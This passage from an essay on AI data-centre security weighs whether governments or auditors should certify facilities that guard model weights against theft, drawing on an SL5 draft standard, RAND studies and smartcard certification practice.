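The draft doesn't require a certificate for the accelerators, where the weights are most exposed. It requires tamper protection for the processor cores and memory, encrypted links between accelerators, and a way to deny access to the rest of the server. The buyer checks a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for instance by confirming that they reject unsigned firmware. As in FIPS 140 testing, the buyer doesn't have to look for ways around a feature.

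Thiergart and colleagues also warn that chip manufacturers must design these features years in advance. AI companies could write a protection profile for accelerators that sets the same requirements for every manufacturer, and they could include the physical attacks that manufacturers now exclude.

### Should governments or auditors certify AI data centres?

The strongest argument for certification is that the company guarding the weights doesn't bear all the harm of losing them. If thieves use a stolen model for cyberattacks, the victims will have had no say in how well the company protected it. RAND argues that one security team's peculiar view of the risk can have effects far beyond the organisation. Without a common standard, companies can also reach very different conclusions about what strong security requires, and outsiders can't compare the companies.

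Certifying sites would also fill a gap that Willis Ware identified in 1970, when he wanted every installation certified along with the design of its equipment. There are far fewer large AI data centres than smartcards, so inspecting each one is feasible. Weights are also easier to contain than AI companies' other secrets. RAND notes in a study of algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, that a company can centralise its weights, while the insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

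Another RAND team reviewed seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care facilities, for lessons that could apply to AI companies. Under these regimes, federal agencies or industry bodies enforce common security standards. This shows that such oversight is workable, though not that it stops foreign intelligence services.

RAND's 2024 report concludes that the security requirements and resources for critical infrastructure don't consistently protect it from foreign states. It lists American intelligence agencies and nuclear power plants among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. Sceptics can therefore argue that certifying a data centre could give governments and investors unwarranted confidence in its security. According to SecurityWeek's account of the report, current methods may not be able to secure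 complex future models that have to interact with the internet.

The mismatch in effort between attackers and evaluators supports the sceptics. In one year, the attacker in the SL5 draft could use 4,000 times as much labour as the three months that ENISA expects for testing a new smartcard chip, and a data centre is far more complicated than a chip. A certificate would also soon be out of date, since an AI company constantly changes its software. Like the owners of the Cisco routers, the company may have to choose between the certified version and the patched one.

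A fixed list of requirements can also draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses, a risk that RAND acknowledges. An auditor may confirm that a company enforces its access policy without noticing that the policy gives too many people access. Auditors would also collect detailed descriptions of every weakness they found, which would make them targets for attackers.

Supporters could answer that the alternative is for companies to judge themselves. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. The sceptics' objections apply mainly to a single pass or fail verdict that stays valid for years, and few of them support self-approval.

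Proposals published so far don't call for compulsory certificates. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, recommends that NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop voluntary security standards to guide the leading developers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to work on hardware, software, staff and buildings. If the necessary hardware still needs such a programme, auditors can't yet require companies to install it.

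Governments could start by certifying parts of the data centre that are small and rarely change. The cap on outgoing data is a good candidate for a Common Criteria certificate, because it has one simple function and a laboratory could examine the whole design, perhaps even with the formal methods of EAL7. It should be examined more strictly than the rest of the site because, under the SL5 draft, it is meant to limit a theft after every other protection has failed. The rest of the site needs people who repeatedly try to steal the weights and report how they did it.
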